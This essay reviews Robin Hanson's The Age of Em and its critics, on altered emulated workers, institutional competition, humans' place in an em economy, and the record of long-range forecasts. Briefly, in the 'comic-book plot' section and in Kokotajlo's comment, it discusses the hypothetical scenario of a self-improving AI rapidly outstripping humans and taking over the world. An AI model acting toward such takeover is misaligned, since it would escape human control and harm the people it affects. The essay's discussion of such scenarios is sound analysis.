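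Alexander's last example is "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. He thinks a worker whose boss controls the switch would be worse off than a slave, and might never want to think about anything except the task at hand. He expects most ems to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

Alexander sees the tweaking of ems as a step towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from his reading of the writer Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to soccer practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and the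 batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. Each change makes the company more efficient, until the economy is growing but nobody is left to benefit from it. He sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one run by fully tweaked ems.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016) that Alexander has "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors". He argued that the benefits of breaks don't seem to depend much on a worker's motivation. A wandering mind takes time from the current task but helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex can help maintain relationships. Hanson's example was Alexander himself, who has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson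 doubted that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and focus harder would make him more productive overall.

This seems right for managers, researchers and anyone else who works with the same people for years. It is less convincing for spurs. An em that exists for an hour to check one contract doesn't need friends, office politics or a love life, and any harm from the stimulant ends when the spur does. Mind-wandering might still help it notice an odd clause, but an employer could leave one spur in ten undrugged for that. Hanson expects spurs to do most em work, so Alexander could be right about most working hours even if Hanson is right about the ems who remember a whole life. Those ems might choose to dose their spurs, as people drink coffee before an exam.

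Reward switches are a bigger problem for Hanson, and his reply doesn't discuss them. His main objection to slavery is that fear is a poor motivator for complex work, but a boss who controlled an em's pleasure wouldn't need fear. The boss would still have to know which behaviour to reward, so the argument from reward switches also depends on how well an employer can measure complex work. If the switch responded to the number of contracts checked, for example, ems would learn to enjoy checking contracts even if they checked them badly.

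Researchers could test part of this now by giving healthy volunteers stimulants for hour-long tasks and months-long projects. They would count the problems the volunteers missed as well as the work they finished. If the drugs helped with the short tasks but not the projects, that would support the split between spurs and longer-lived ems. Ems could settle the matter quickly by running two copies of the same team and drugging only one.

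### Changing a brain nobody understands

How far ems could be altered depends on how hard it is to change brains usefully. According to McCluskey's review, Hanson thinks human-level intelligence requires complex, opaque systems, so it would be "quite a while" before anyone could make dramatically different ems. Hanson accepts that moderate improvements could come fairly soon, at most doubling IQ, before further changes bring diminishing returns. McCluskey found Hanson's reasons for thinking these improvements would have only small effects "somewhat plausible", but expected them to convince few sceptics.

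Tom West, a commenter on Econlib, couldn't imagine engineers emulating a whole brain without learning vastly more about how each part works, especially with an unlimited supply of subjects to experiment on. He thought they would keep the intellect and remove self-awareness, so that nobody would have to motivate ems or fear them. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. His reply answers that specific proposal, but not West's point that engineers would learn much more about the brain by experimenting on emulations.

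If, as Hanson assumes, no one understands ems' minds well, they would be much harder to redesign than to drug. Doctors found useful psychiatric drugs largely by trial and error, and they still don't fully understand how many of them work. Brains also tolerate some very large changes, since people can function with half of the brain removed. So this assumption makes it unlikely that engineers would soon build a new kind of mind from an em, but it doesn't rule out most of what Alexander describes. Any limit on drugging ems would have to come from lost productivity or from ems' legal right to refuse.

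The em era's speed also makes it harder to assume that brains will remain poorly understood. Em researchers would have a subjective millennium or two to study brains that they could copy, alter and restore. They would also have a financial incentive. A commenter under Hanson's reply to Alexander pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing could take over a whole industry. Hanson can reply that most research would still be expensive and that useful innovation mostly comes from elsewhere, but his picture of em life depends on these limits holding for the whole period it describes.

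Emulated animals would provide early evidence. If researchers could emulate a mouse accurately but still couldn't improve its memory or suppress its appetite without harming it, that would support Hanson's premise. Quick success with useful changes would cast serious doubt on it before anyone had scanned a human brain. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias expected emulations to be useful to science long before they were safe enough to put to work. In that case, researchers would probably have learned many tweaks from faulty early versions, and employers might never hire an unaltered em.

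## What does a description without a plot gain, and what does it leave out?

Even if ems stayed recognisably human, Hanson would have to choose which of their lives to describe, and he does this without telling a story. In *Age of Em Paperback* (2018), on Overcoming Bias, he joked that his book resembles science fiction, but with "no plot, no characters" and a world that makes sense. Leaving out the plot lets him notice things a novelist would miss, but also lets him pass over events that could determine what kind of society ems end up with.

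### What a novelist would skip

The ems in Hanson's chapter summaries are mostly old and busy. Because most are near their most productive age, he expects them to prefer peace to excitement, form strong attachments, and lie and break the law less than younger people do. A novelist would probably write about a young em who escapes instead. Such ems may well exist, since if one em in a million rebelled, a population of a trillion would include a million rebels. But readers who knew the em world only from novels about rebels would be wrong about nearly everyone in it.

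Hanson thinks historical novels make our ancestors seem too modern, and that science fiction makes the same mistake about our descendants. Caplan disagreed on Econlib. He has read a lot of fiction written in earlier eras and finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those in modern novels, so he sees "a largely constant human nature". He meant this as a criticism, but if true it would help Hanson, who relies on findings about people today to describe people in a very different economy.

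Hanson also has to make his claims in one field fit those in another. For example, he chose the typical em speed partly to suit careers and meetings, but it also affects how ems would experience the physical world. He reckons that a faster em needs a proportionally smaller body to control it naturally, so a kilo-em, which runs at the typical speed, would need a body about a millimetre tall to do physical work. Gravity would seem a thousand times weaker to this em. A cup that slid off a table one millimetre high would take about 14 thousandths of a second to land, which the em would experience as 14 seconds.

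The ems' speed and their economy's growth together rule out a lot of travel and trade. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander notes that an hour's flight from New York to Los Angeles would last about 40 subjective days for a kilo-em. Shipping goods ties up money. If interest rates match an economy that doubles every month, cargo that cost $100 and spends two weeks at sea has to sell for about $141 to cover the interest. At today's growth rate, the interest would be about 18 cents. A novelist could add a busy port to an em city for atmosphere, but Hanson would have to explain who could afford to use it.

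Hanson draws some conclusions that no story would need. He expects em buildings to resist earthquakes less well than ours, presumably because owners replace them sooner. If a serious earthquake hits a city once a century on average, a building that stands for 100 years has about a 63 percent chance of going through one, compared with 1 percent for a building that stands for a year. Strengthening the short-lived building would rarely be worth the money, though a novelist would probably make the earthquake happen.

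Hanson even combines labour markets with dating. If employers want two hours of work from women for every hour from men, there could still be equal numbers of men and women to pair off, as long as each woman sends out twice as many spurs or runs twice as fast.

The lack of a plot makes the book harder to read. Caplan wrote on Econlib that it "still reads like a diary", and Hanson himself calls it a "dense semi-encyclopedia". Alexander explained it to his own readers with a made-up story in which a copy of Elon Musk and a copy of Taylor Swift start dating, with advice from their clans on the problems such couples usually have. Musk then gets a job that runs at 10,000 times human speed, while Swift's nightclub runs at 100 times, so three hours of his evening would last less than two minutes for her. They part, but she lets him have her code, and when he is lonely he pays to run a fast copy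 of her. Hanson writes that differences in speed create a class system, but Alexander's story makes it much easier to imagine living in one. Sandberg predicts in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that future fiction about uploaded minds will be partly defined by its relation to Hanson's scenario, so more such stories may follow.

A story also tends to take sides, and Hanson says he tries not to. He explains in the paperback's preface that if he said whether he loved or hated the em world, critics could accuse him of bending the analysis to fit. But Caplan writes on Econlib that Hanson routinely presents the em era favourably, and that when someone finds his reassurance unconvincing, he protests that he is only describing it. Hanson's chapter on evaluation supports Caplan, since it concludes that the em world does well by several common standards.

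### Beginnings, wars and endings

Hanson describes an economy that has already settled, so he spends little time on how it got there. He discusses which enabling technology might come last, and he notes that the first cities to support ems and the first people to have their brains scanned would gain an advantage. But he doesn't follow one of those cities through its first year, when its neighbours might copy it, ban trade with it or bomb it.

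Hanson's summary of war describes tendencies but no particular events. Ems are poor, which suggests more war, but they are also old, which suggests less. Big cities suggest fewer small wars and more big ones. These tendencies might help estimate how often ems would fight, but they don't identify the sides or what they would fight over.

Musgrave counts about two and a half pages on war in the book. He suggests that ems would fight over status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, which he thinks would make war more likely because they are hard to divide. Two clans can't both rank first, for example. War might then produce coercive central authorities, and Musgrave says Hanson would need an account of the state to describe them.

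Hanson does have a chapter on politics, and he thinks strong rulers are more feasible among ems, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put copies of himself in positions of trust. But this strengthens Musgrave's objection, because a ruler with that much control over a city could presumably ration copying within it. Hanson could answer that the city would fall behind its rivals, which may be true, but only if the city can't conquer them.

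Musgrave also worries that a single predatory em that could reproduce might upset a peaceful society, much as one lion changes life for a herd of sheep. Hanson's attention to typical lives is a disadvantage here, because copying could make even a one-in-a-million em the most common kind. Someone who studies office hours can safely ignore workers that unusual.

The ending is missing for a different reason, since Hanson says he can forecast little beyond the em era. In a comment under Alexander's review, Daniel Kokotajlo called the scenario "very incomplete" because he expected ems to create AI far superior to humans after about two years. He thought that what then happened to humans would depend on who built the AI and how much effort they put into safety. Ems' speed would make safety easier, in his view, but fierce competition among them would discourage it. Hanson later added sections called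 "Foom" (slang for a sudden explosion in machine intelligence) and "After Ems" to the paperback.

### The humans outside the cities

Hanson warns readers early on that he "mostly ignores humans", by which he means biological ones. In his chapter summary, he describes them as marginal to the em world, which makes their lives harder to predict. He forecasts that they can't earn wages, that their total wealth rises fast while their share of all wealth falls, and that ems feel gratitude towards them but not respect.

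Caplan complains that humans get about 2 percent of the book when they deserve half. He takes "your descendants" to mean biological humans, whereas Hanson includes ems. Eight billion humans would be less than 1 percent of a population that included a trillion ems, so if ems count as people, 2 percent is more than the humans' share, and Hanson is following his rule of describing typical lives. Otherwise, he has written mostly about machinery and very little about the people who live with it.

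Hanson's reply that very little happens to humans during the em era answers some of Caplan's questions better than others. Caplan wants to know how many children humans would have once they were rich and idle. A pregnancy takes nine months, so an era of a year or two would end before anyone could tell. Religious beliefs also tend to change slowly. But Caplan also asks about happiness and political partisanship, which can change within weeks. There seems to be enough here for a chapter, since most working people would have lost their jobs during the era or shortly before it, and many countries would hold an election while it lasted.

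Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whether "marginal" is the right word for humans in the em world. Caplan asks readers to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He argues that nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company, and that nobody pities General Motors' main shareholders for not assembling the cars. Hanson replies that he used the language of people at his talks, who complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action even when they understood that humans might own most of the em world.

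Ownership may give humans less control than Caplan expects, though, because an em manager could live through years between checks on the accounts. Hanson asked a commenter on Econlib how much control stockholders have over public firms even today.

Caplan and Hanson mostly discuss humans as a group, but the group could become very rich while many of its members had nothing. Hanson advises people who want to survive in an em world to move their assets away from wages. Someone who had only wages would lose them, gain nothing directly from growth, and depend on relatives, charity or the government. A novelist would quite likely write about such a person, but an average of human wealth can't show how they would live.

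### Competition in place of a plot

Hanson still has to explain how the first scan leads to a settled society, and he relies mostly on competition. He expects rivals to replace inefficient firms and practices faster than they do now. On Econlib, Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages of the book and found this claim reasonable. If it holds for institutions as well as machines, how the era begins hardly matters, because ems would end up with efficient institutions anyway.

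Hanson suggests some unusual institutions. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on packages, so a firm could offer $100 for a building site, a cooling pipe and a data link together, and nothing for any of them alone. Hanson thinks cities could use these auctions instead of central zoning. In a decision market, speculators bet on what would happen under each of several policies, and a firm or city consults the prices before choosing one. He also mentions random juries of voters, the sale of votes and citizenship, and a legal system with less prison and more blackmail.

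Alexander noticed that Hanson already favours most of these reforms. He calls the book a "manifesto", among other things, because Hanson assumes that competition leads to optimal institutions and so can explain his ideas about them to "thousands of people who think they're reading fun science-fiction". Alexander thinks this is a great way to publicise ideas but a dangerous way to forecast. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins used similar reasoning to predict that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

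The charge is only partly fair. Hanson writes that ems "may" adopt these practices, and he also predicts things that nobody would advocate, such as expensive lobbying by coalitions of clans and worse nepotism than ours. He lists likely market failures too, such as ems that run too fast and cities that aren't dense enough. But he has promoted prediction markets for decades with mixed results. If they are as useful as he thinks, he needs to explain why competition hasn't already spread them through today's firms, and why it would among ems. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, he defends the usefulness of human traits but doesn't address the charge.

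In *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2016) challenges the assumption itself. He accepts that firms in real markets become somewhat more alike, but thinks politics and homophily (people's tendency to deal with others like themselves) cause this at least as much as the discovery of efficient solutions does. He writes that evolution may lead societies to new arrangements, "but haltingly, and in unexpected ways". He therefore thinks social scientists should look for the forces that limit the range of possible futures rather than try to predict a specific one.

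Hanson replied in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that forecasters can predict how carbon emissions will change the climate without knowing the weather on any given day. He asked whether Farrell really believed that societies are as likely to move away from efficient institutions as towards them. That would be hard to defend, but while a general tendency towards efficiency is like the climate, a particular city's adoption of decision markets is closer to the weather. Hanson's reply therefore gives much less support to any item on his list than to the general forecast that ems would manage firms better than we do.

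### When the better system loses

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets keep profitable firms, whether or not anyone at those firms understands why they succeed. This supports Hanson, because ems wouldn't need to know which institutions were best. But a firm only has to do well compared with its actual rivals, so selection can favour only the best of what somebody has already tried.

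Selection can also be slow. Suppose 1 percent of the em economy uses a better way of running firms, and those firms double in size 1.1 times a month while the rest double once. If nobody imitates them, they would need about five and a half years to become half of the economy, much longer than the whole em era. To reach half in two years, they would have to grow about 28 percent faster than the rest. Takeovers and imitation could spread a good practice far sooner, since ems think quickly, but the politics and homophily that Farrell describes have the most influence on imitation.

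Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), explained how a practice can survive because everyone else uses it. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. (Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that a rival keyboard was better.) W. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showed with a formal model how small early events can decide which of two technologies takes over. In a simple version of this idea, a firm switches to a new system only if:

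quality advantage of the new system > r × (users of the old system − users of the new system)

Here r is what each additional user adds to a system's value. Suppose decision markets are worth $10,000 a year more to a firm than committees, but each additional firm using either system adds $100 to that system's yearly value, because its users can share software, lawyers and trained staff. A firm acting alone will keep its committee if over 100 more firms use committees than use decision markets. Ems would inherit human institutions, so committees would start with a very large lead.

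Copying would weaken some of these effects. A clan could teach one typist to use a better keyboard and then make a million copies of her, so only one typist would need retraining. A clan that worked in a thousand firms might also persuade them all to switch at once. It therefore seems reasonable to expect quick improvements in anything that one clan or firm can change by itself, such as training and working hours. Improvements in laws, voting and city planning are less certain, because everyone in a city has to change them together. Rival cities could push each other to improve, but Hanson expects only a few large ones, so there would be few to choose between.

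Early events also matter a great deal in Hanson's own scenario. If the first few dozen people scanned filled most jobs before equally talented people were scanned, their habits and politics could shape em society long after the reasons for choosing them no longer applied. A different first few dozen might produce a different culture, and competition wouldn't necessarily remove the difference.

Farrell suggests Hannu Rajaniemi's novels as an example of how differently things could turn out. In the novels, the techniques that create emulated minds, called gogols, can also reshape and break them, and the result is a vast hierarchy of exploitation instead of a market. Farrell thinks the difference between Hanson's work and good science fiction is trivial, because both make readers think about a wider range of futures. He also complains that he couldn't tell whether Hanson's ems were free workers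 or slaves. Hanson answered that much of the book, though not all of it, doesn't depend on this. He added that Rajaniemi had endorsed the book, and asked how Farrell could expect more hierarchy if nobody can forecast such things. That is a fair question, but Farrell can use Rajaniemi's world against Hanson without thinking it likely, as long as such a society could last once it had begun.

### The comic-book plot

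Hanson's harshest criticism is of a scenario that does have a plot. Some writers on AI expect that a machine that could improve its own design would soon become vastly more intelligent than anyone else. Hanson writes that this "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". In such a plot, a lone genius builds an AI in a secret lab, and the AI invents super-weapons and takes over the world.

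Alexander was "a little bit offended" that Hanson had dismissed only this idea as too weird, just after describing the sex lives of uploaded minds in millimetre-high robot bodies. Without the words "genius" and "super-villain", he says, the scenario is just that some group, perhaps at Google or a university, builds an AI that can edit its own source code, and its intelligence grows very quickly. He finds this no weirder than civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two. Hanson has allowed up to ten years for that transition, but that is hardly less strange.

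Sounding like a comic book is poor evidence against a forecast. In 1945 scientists at a secret laboratory in the New Mexico desert finished a weapon that could destroy a city. That would have sounded just as far-fetched a decade earlier, although the project needed more than 100,000 workers, not a lone genius. Hanson's more serious objection is that one small place is unlikely to get so far ahead of everywhere else. But in his argument with Caplan about growth, he suggested that a single city or nation might dominate the world by removing obstacles to the em economy before others did. His disagreement with Alexander is therefore partly about how small the place could be and how quickly rivals could copy it.

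Alexander also turns the accusation back on Hanson, who he thinks makes a mistake similar to one in *Star Wars*. People in the films have ships that travel between the stars but still need human pilots to fly their fighters, because audiences want to watch people. However strange Hanson's em world gets, its inhabitants still fall in love, form clans and go on vacation, which Alexander says makes the book "fascinating, engaging, and probably wrong".

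Hanson keeps ems human because he relies on findings about people, not to entertain readers. Those findings would apply much less to a mind that wasn't copied from a person. But this isn't evidence that the first machines to replace human workers would be anything like us.

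## How confident is the book, and do past forecasts justify it?

Hanson agrees with Alexander that the book's picture is probably wrong, at least as a whole. In a passage quoted in Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the chance that his exact scenario happens at "much less than one in a thousand". But he expects his analysis to be relevant to many similar scenarios. He expects it to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent without assuming they do.

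### What the percentages imply

We can combine the two percentages to see how likely Hanson might think his assumptions are:

overall usefulness = p × u + (1 − p) × v

Here p is the chance that the key assumptions hold, u is how often the analysis is useful if they hold, and v is how often it is useful if they don't. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, v is zero. If we also treat Hanson's minimum figures as his actual estimates, then 0.10 = p × 0.30, and p is about one in three.

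That is much higher than the 1 percent that Hanson told Horgan was enough to justify a book about a scenario. It also seems high for a list of assumptions that all have to hold. If the list had four independent items, each would need a probability of about 76 percent.

Hanson never states that his assumptions have a one-in-three chance of holding, and his percentages don't commit him to that figure. His argument about wages would apply to any software that did human work and was cheap to copy, so the analysis could be useful even if ems never arrive. If it had a 5 percent chance of being useful when the assumptions failed, they would need only a 20 percent chance of holding. If that 5 percent were 10 percent, Hanson could reach his overall minimum even if the assumptions were certain to fail. A 20 percent chance of the assumptions holding would also be enough if the analysis were useful half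 the time when they held and never when they failed.

Caplan could accept Hanson's 30 percent and still think the 10 percent was far too high, because he was willing to give ems a 1 percent chance of arriving within a century. On that estimate, even an analysis that was useful in every em world would be useful in only 1 percent of futures, unless it also applied to worlds without ems.

### Can anyone score "usefully informed"?

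It isn't clear what Hanson means by "30% of future situations." He could mean 30 percent of possible futures, which is roughly how Wescott reported it, or 30 percent of the situations people face within one future. In the second case, an em city's planners might find the book helpful on cooling and wages but no help on war.

Either way, Hanson would need to say what counts as useful. Vanston, who chairs the consultancy Technology Futures, argues that a forecast's value depends on how much it improves decisions, and that the best forecasts often don't come true because people act to prevent them. If a government read Hanson's account of near-subsistence wages and successfully limited the copying of emulations, the forecast would have been useful partly because it failed. A forecast can also be accurate but useless if everybody already expected it.

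This is a reasonable standard, but it can make a forecaster hard to criticise. The futurist Andy Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, describes how futurists respond when clients ask about the profession's track record. They first explain that forecasts are meant to stimulate thought and that trying to get the future right is futile. This sometimes satisfies the client, but often the client politely asks again.

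Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes one possible way to judge imprecise forecasts. The forecaster writes down the claim, gives examples of what would satisfy it, and names judges who will later decide whether it came true. The forecast is then partly about what the judges will say. The forecasting site Metaculus did this with a question about whether certain low-energy nuclear technologies would prove effective before 2019. Two named people would decide whether the evidence was "fairly convincing", and a panel of three physicists would settle any disagreement.

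To score Hanson this way, judges could sample decisions from the first year of an em economy and ask, for each one, whether someone who had read the book would have chosen better than a similar person who hadn't. They should also ask how often the reader would have chosen worse, which Hanson's percentages don't measure. If the book helped in 30 percent of situations and misled readers in 40 percent, it would meet his conditional minimum but could still do more harm than good.

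### Twenty claims at 90 percent

Hanson's figure of much less than one in a thousand for his exact scenario is less modest than it sounds, because similarly low odds would apply to almost any detailed book. If a book makes 20 independent claims and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all are true is only 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, even though 18 of them are true on average. With 66 such claims, the chance falls below one in a thousand. Hanson makes far more than 66 claims, so he could be 90 percent sure of each one and still give the exact scenario tiny odds.

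Many of Hanson's claims rely on the same assumptions, however, which makes it more likely that all of them are right, but also more likely that most of them are wrong. Suppose 20 claims all depend on governments allowing unrestricted copying, which is 90 percent likely. If each claim is 98 percent likely when copying is unrestricted and 18 percent likely when it isn't, each is 90 percent likely overall. The chance that all 20 are true is then about 60 percent, compared with 12 percent if the claims were independent. But there is also a 10 percent chance that governments restrict copying, in which case about 16 of the 20 claims would be wrong.

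People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on people attending a forecasting conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher odds, although the first event includes every case of the second. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

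Hanson's explanations can have the same effect. "Ems live in a few dense cities" sounds more likely once he adds that signal delays make distant meetings uncomfortable. If the delay is a good argument for cities, readers should become more confident in that claim when they learn about it. But cities and short meeting distances together still can't be more likely than cities alone.

Sandberg thinks scenario planning uses details to draw readers into a range of possibilities, and he presents Hanson's single scenario as a tool for thinking about useful action. Hanson writes that a scenario can guide action if it is similar to what happens. Even an unlikely detail can be useful for this, because it gives readers who expect something else, such as rationed copying, something specific to change. A forecast that said only that work would change a lot would be hard to revise in this way. But this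 approach works only if readers treat the details as replaceable, and Hanson's style doesn't always encourage them to.

### Two pages on swearing

Alexander raises this problem on Slate Star Codex. He says Hanson "is not explicitly overconfident", given the percentages, but that "in an implicit sense" the level of detail is weird, such as two pages on what sort of swear words the far future might use. Alexander also thinks the style makes this worse, because Hanson uses much the same professorial tone for cooling pipes and for romance, and at some point Alexander started to wonder whether Hanson was joking. In one passage, Hanson estimates that the value per minute of a relationship with an equal could not fall much below half that of one with the "best available open source lover".

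A writer can reasonably spend two pages on a weak guess if the subject is interesting, so Hanson's two pages on swearing don't necessarily mean he is sure about it. He warns readers that many of his guesses are weak. The claim that ems would swear at all is one of the safest in the book, but which words they would use is much less certain.

But that warning covers all of his guesses, so readers can't tell from it whether he is more confident about swearing or about the number of em cities. He also often cites a study of people today and then draws several conclusions about ems from it. For example, he cites research that wars are distributed evenly across all possible sizes. The research may be good evidence about past wars, but it doesn't show how well the pattern would carry over to ems, and a reader who sees the name and date might trust the claim about ems as much as the claim about past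 wars.

Rough probabilities next to the main claims would have helped a lot, because, as Open Philanthropy points out, people use words like "likely" for very different degrees of confidence. Readers could also check whether claims Hanson considered 80 percent likely came true more often than those he considered 40 percent likely.

### The precedents Hanson cites

Hanson defends long-range forecasting with a list of successes, which Alexander quotes at length. The simplest are forecasts of battery and solar cell costs. These costs tend to follow a power law, in which each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about the same percentage. But a forecaster needs years of data to fit such a curve, and there are no data on ems.

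Hanson's largest sample is about a thousand technology forecasts, for which he cites Charbonneau and colleagues. Steven Charbonneau was a researcher on a large US defence project that checked old technology forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project's 2012 report took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence. Hanson's sample is presumably those 1,055 forecasts.

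Hanson says the forecasts did significantly better than random, even 10 to 25 years ahead, and that this held separately for "many different methods". The blog post *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* lists the 2012 report's main findings, which mostly support him. Six of the eight methods did significantly better than random guessing. The other two, qualitative trend analysis and "gaming and scenarios", also did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hanson's method doesn't exactly match any on the list, but it's probably closest to scenarios, one of the two with the weakest evidence.

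It is also unclear what counts as a random guess about the date of an invention, whereas a coin toss is an obvious baseline for a yes-or-no question. Open Philanthropy doesn't find the project's baselines convincing. Without a good baseline, a forecaster can look accurate by predicting easy things.

Hanson adds that the milestones tended to arrive a few years before the forecast date. The 2012 report did find this, but the same group's previous study had a different result. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were about equally likely to be too early or too late. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though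 the reason wasn't clear from the data.

The researchers could only check forecasts that were specific enough, which excludes many of Hanson's. "Kilo-ems will typically meet within 15 kilometres of each other" would probably qualify. "Ems feel gratitude towards humans but not respect" probably wouldn't, unless people first agreed on how to measure gratitude.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred technologies

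Hanson also cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

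Hanson reports that the book was 80 percent correct on computers and communication and 50 percent correct on other technology. The 80 percent is right, but Albright says that every other field scored 50 percent or less, so Hanson treats an upper limit as an average. The experts rated about 45 of the 100 forecasts as accurate. If 20 of the 100 had been about computers and communication, for example, the rest would have been right about 36 percent of the time.

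Kahn and Wiener are an even worse precedent for confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that their 100 main innovations were very likely. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a milder reading, in which they meant that most of the items had perhaps a 65 to 90 percent chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities of up to 83 percent. The main 100 must then have been above 83 percent, and they came true about half as often as Kahn and Wiener expected, so Muehlhauser concludes that the two were hugely overconfident.

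Hanson's percentages are far more cautious, since he claims to usefully inform only 30 percent of situations. The record of past forecasts would be strong evidence against him if he had claimed that 90 percent of his conditional forecasts would come true. Given his actual claim, it mostly shows that forecasters can be right often enough to be worth reading and still badly misjudge how often they are right.

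### Peas as large as beets

Alexander objects that nearly all of these precedents look only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most are simple numerical estimates, not descriptions of a society. The exception is the 1900 article in which John Watkins described life a hundred years later. Hanson says Watkins did a good job of forecasting "many basic features of society".

Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins was broadly right that people would send pictures and make telephone calls to anywhere in the world. He was wrong that peas would be as large as beets and strawberries as large as apples, and that people would have wiped out all animals and insects. He also expected cities to move all their traffic underground or overhead, stores to deliver purchases through pneumatic tubes, and people to look down on anyone who couldn't walk ten miles at a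 stretch.

Alexander accepted eight of Watkins's 28 forecasts, or 29 percent. That is close to Hanson's conditional minimum, but the two figures measure different things. Alexander's count is also one sceptical reader's opinion, and a panel like Albright's might accept a few more or a few fewer. Still, only a very generous panel would judge Watkins's forecasts a success.

The more serious problem for Hanson is that Watkins's correct predictions, as Alexander notes, were mostly of technologies slightly beyond what already existed. Watkins did much worse at predicting how people would live with technology, which is the subject of most of *The Age of Em*. George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and those about the effects of technology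 were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Experts did no better in their own fields than anyone else.

Hanson's remaining example is Xanadu, a project to build a system of linked documents, which he was involved in from 1984 to 1993. He says its participants correctly anticipated many key aspects of the World Wide Web. They may well have, but people who are building something have usually thought hard about what it will do, and Hanson doesn't count the other projects of the time that expected a different future.

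In his review of the book, the science writer Brian Clegg accuses Hanson of cherry-picking. He argues that some guesses about the future are bound to come true, and that Hanson's examples mostly look accurate in hindsight. The charge seems fair for Watkins and Xanadu, but it is less fair for Kahn and Wiener, since Albright's experts rated all 100 items on their list, or for the thousand technology forecasts, which researchers collected without first picking out the successes.

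### What later studies add

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extended the defence project to subjects other than technology. Open Philanthropy chose the documents, and Mullins's team took 761 usable forecasts from them, all of which looked at least ten years ahead. The team managed to check 435. About 35 percent were successful, with large differences between methods and subjects:

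| Grouping | Forecasts | Successful | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By method | Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| By method | Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| By method | Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| By method | Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| By method | Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| By subject | Demographics | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| By subject | Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
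| By subject | Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |

These results are a bad sign for a long-range scenario about an economy, but they don't show why such forecasts fail. More than half of the economic forecasts used games and scenarios, so either the subject or the method could be the problem. All but one of the expert-opinion forecasts came from a single document published in 1964, and those experts may have been unusually poor forecasters.

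Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those exactly ten years ahead. This seems encouraging for Hanson, but the longer forecasts may have done as well partly because they were allowed larger errors. Mullins allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, while a 30-year forecast could be off by nine.

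The same rule would give strange results for Hanson. In 2016 he guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century. Treated as a forecast for 2116, his guess would count as a success if ems arrived between 2086 and 2146, but as a failure if they arrived in 2060. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, found that treating every forecast as a claim about timing led to counterintuitive judgments, and it advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

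Other research covers even less of what Hanson attempts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed 1990s forecasts of the weapons and other systems that armies would have by 2020. These forecasts looked far enough ahead to be a useful comparison, but they covered individual technologies, while Hanson describes a whole society.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 political and economic predictions from 284 experts. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many tools and often changed direction did better than those who applied one big idea everywhere. It is hard to say which kind Hanson is, because he borrows from a dozen fields and hedges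 a lot, but derives much of the em world from cheap copying and competition.

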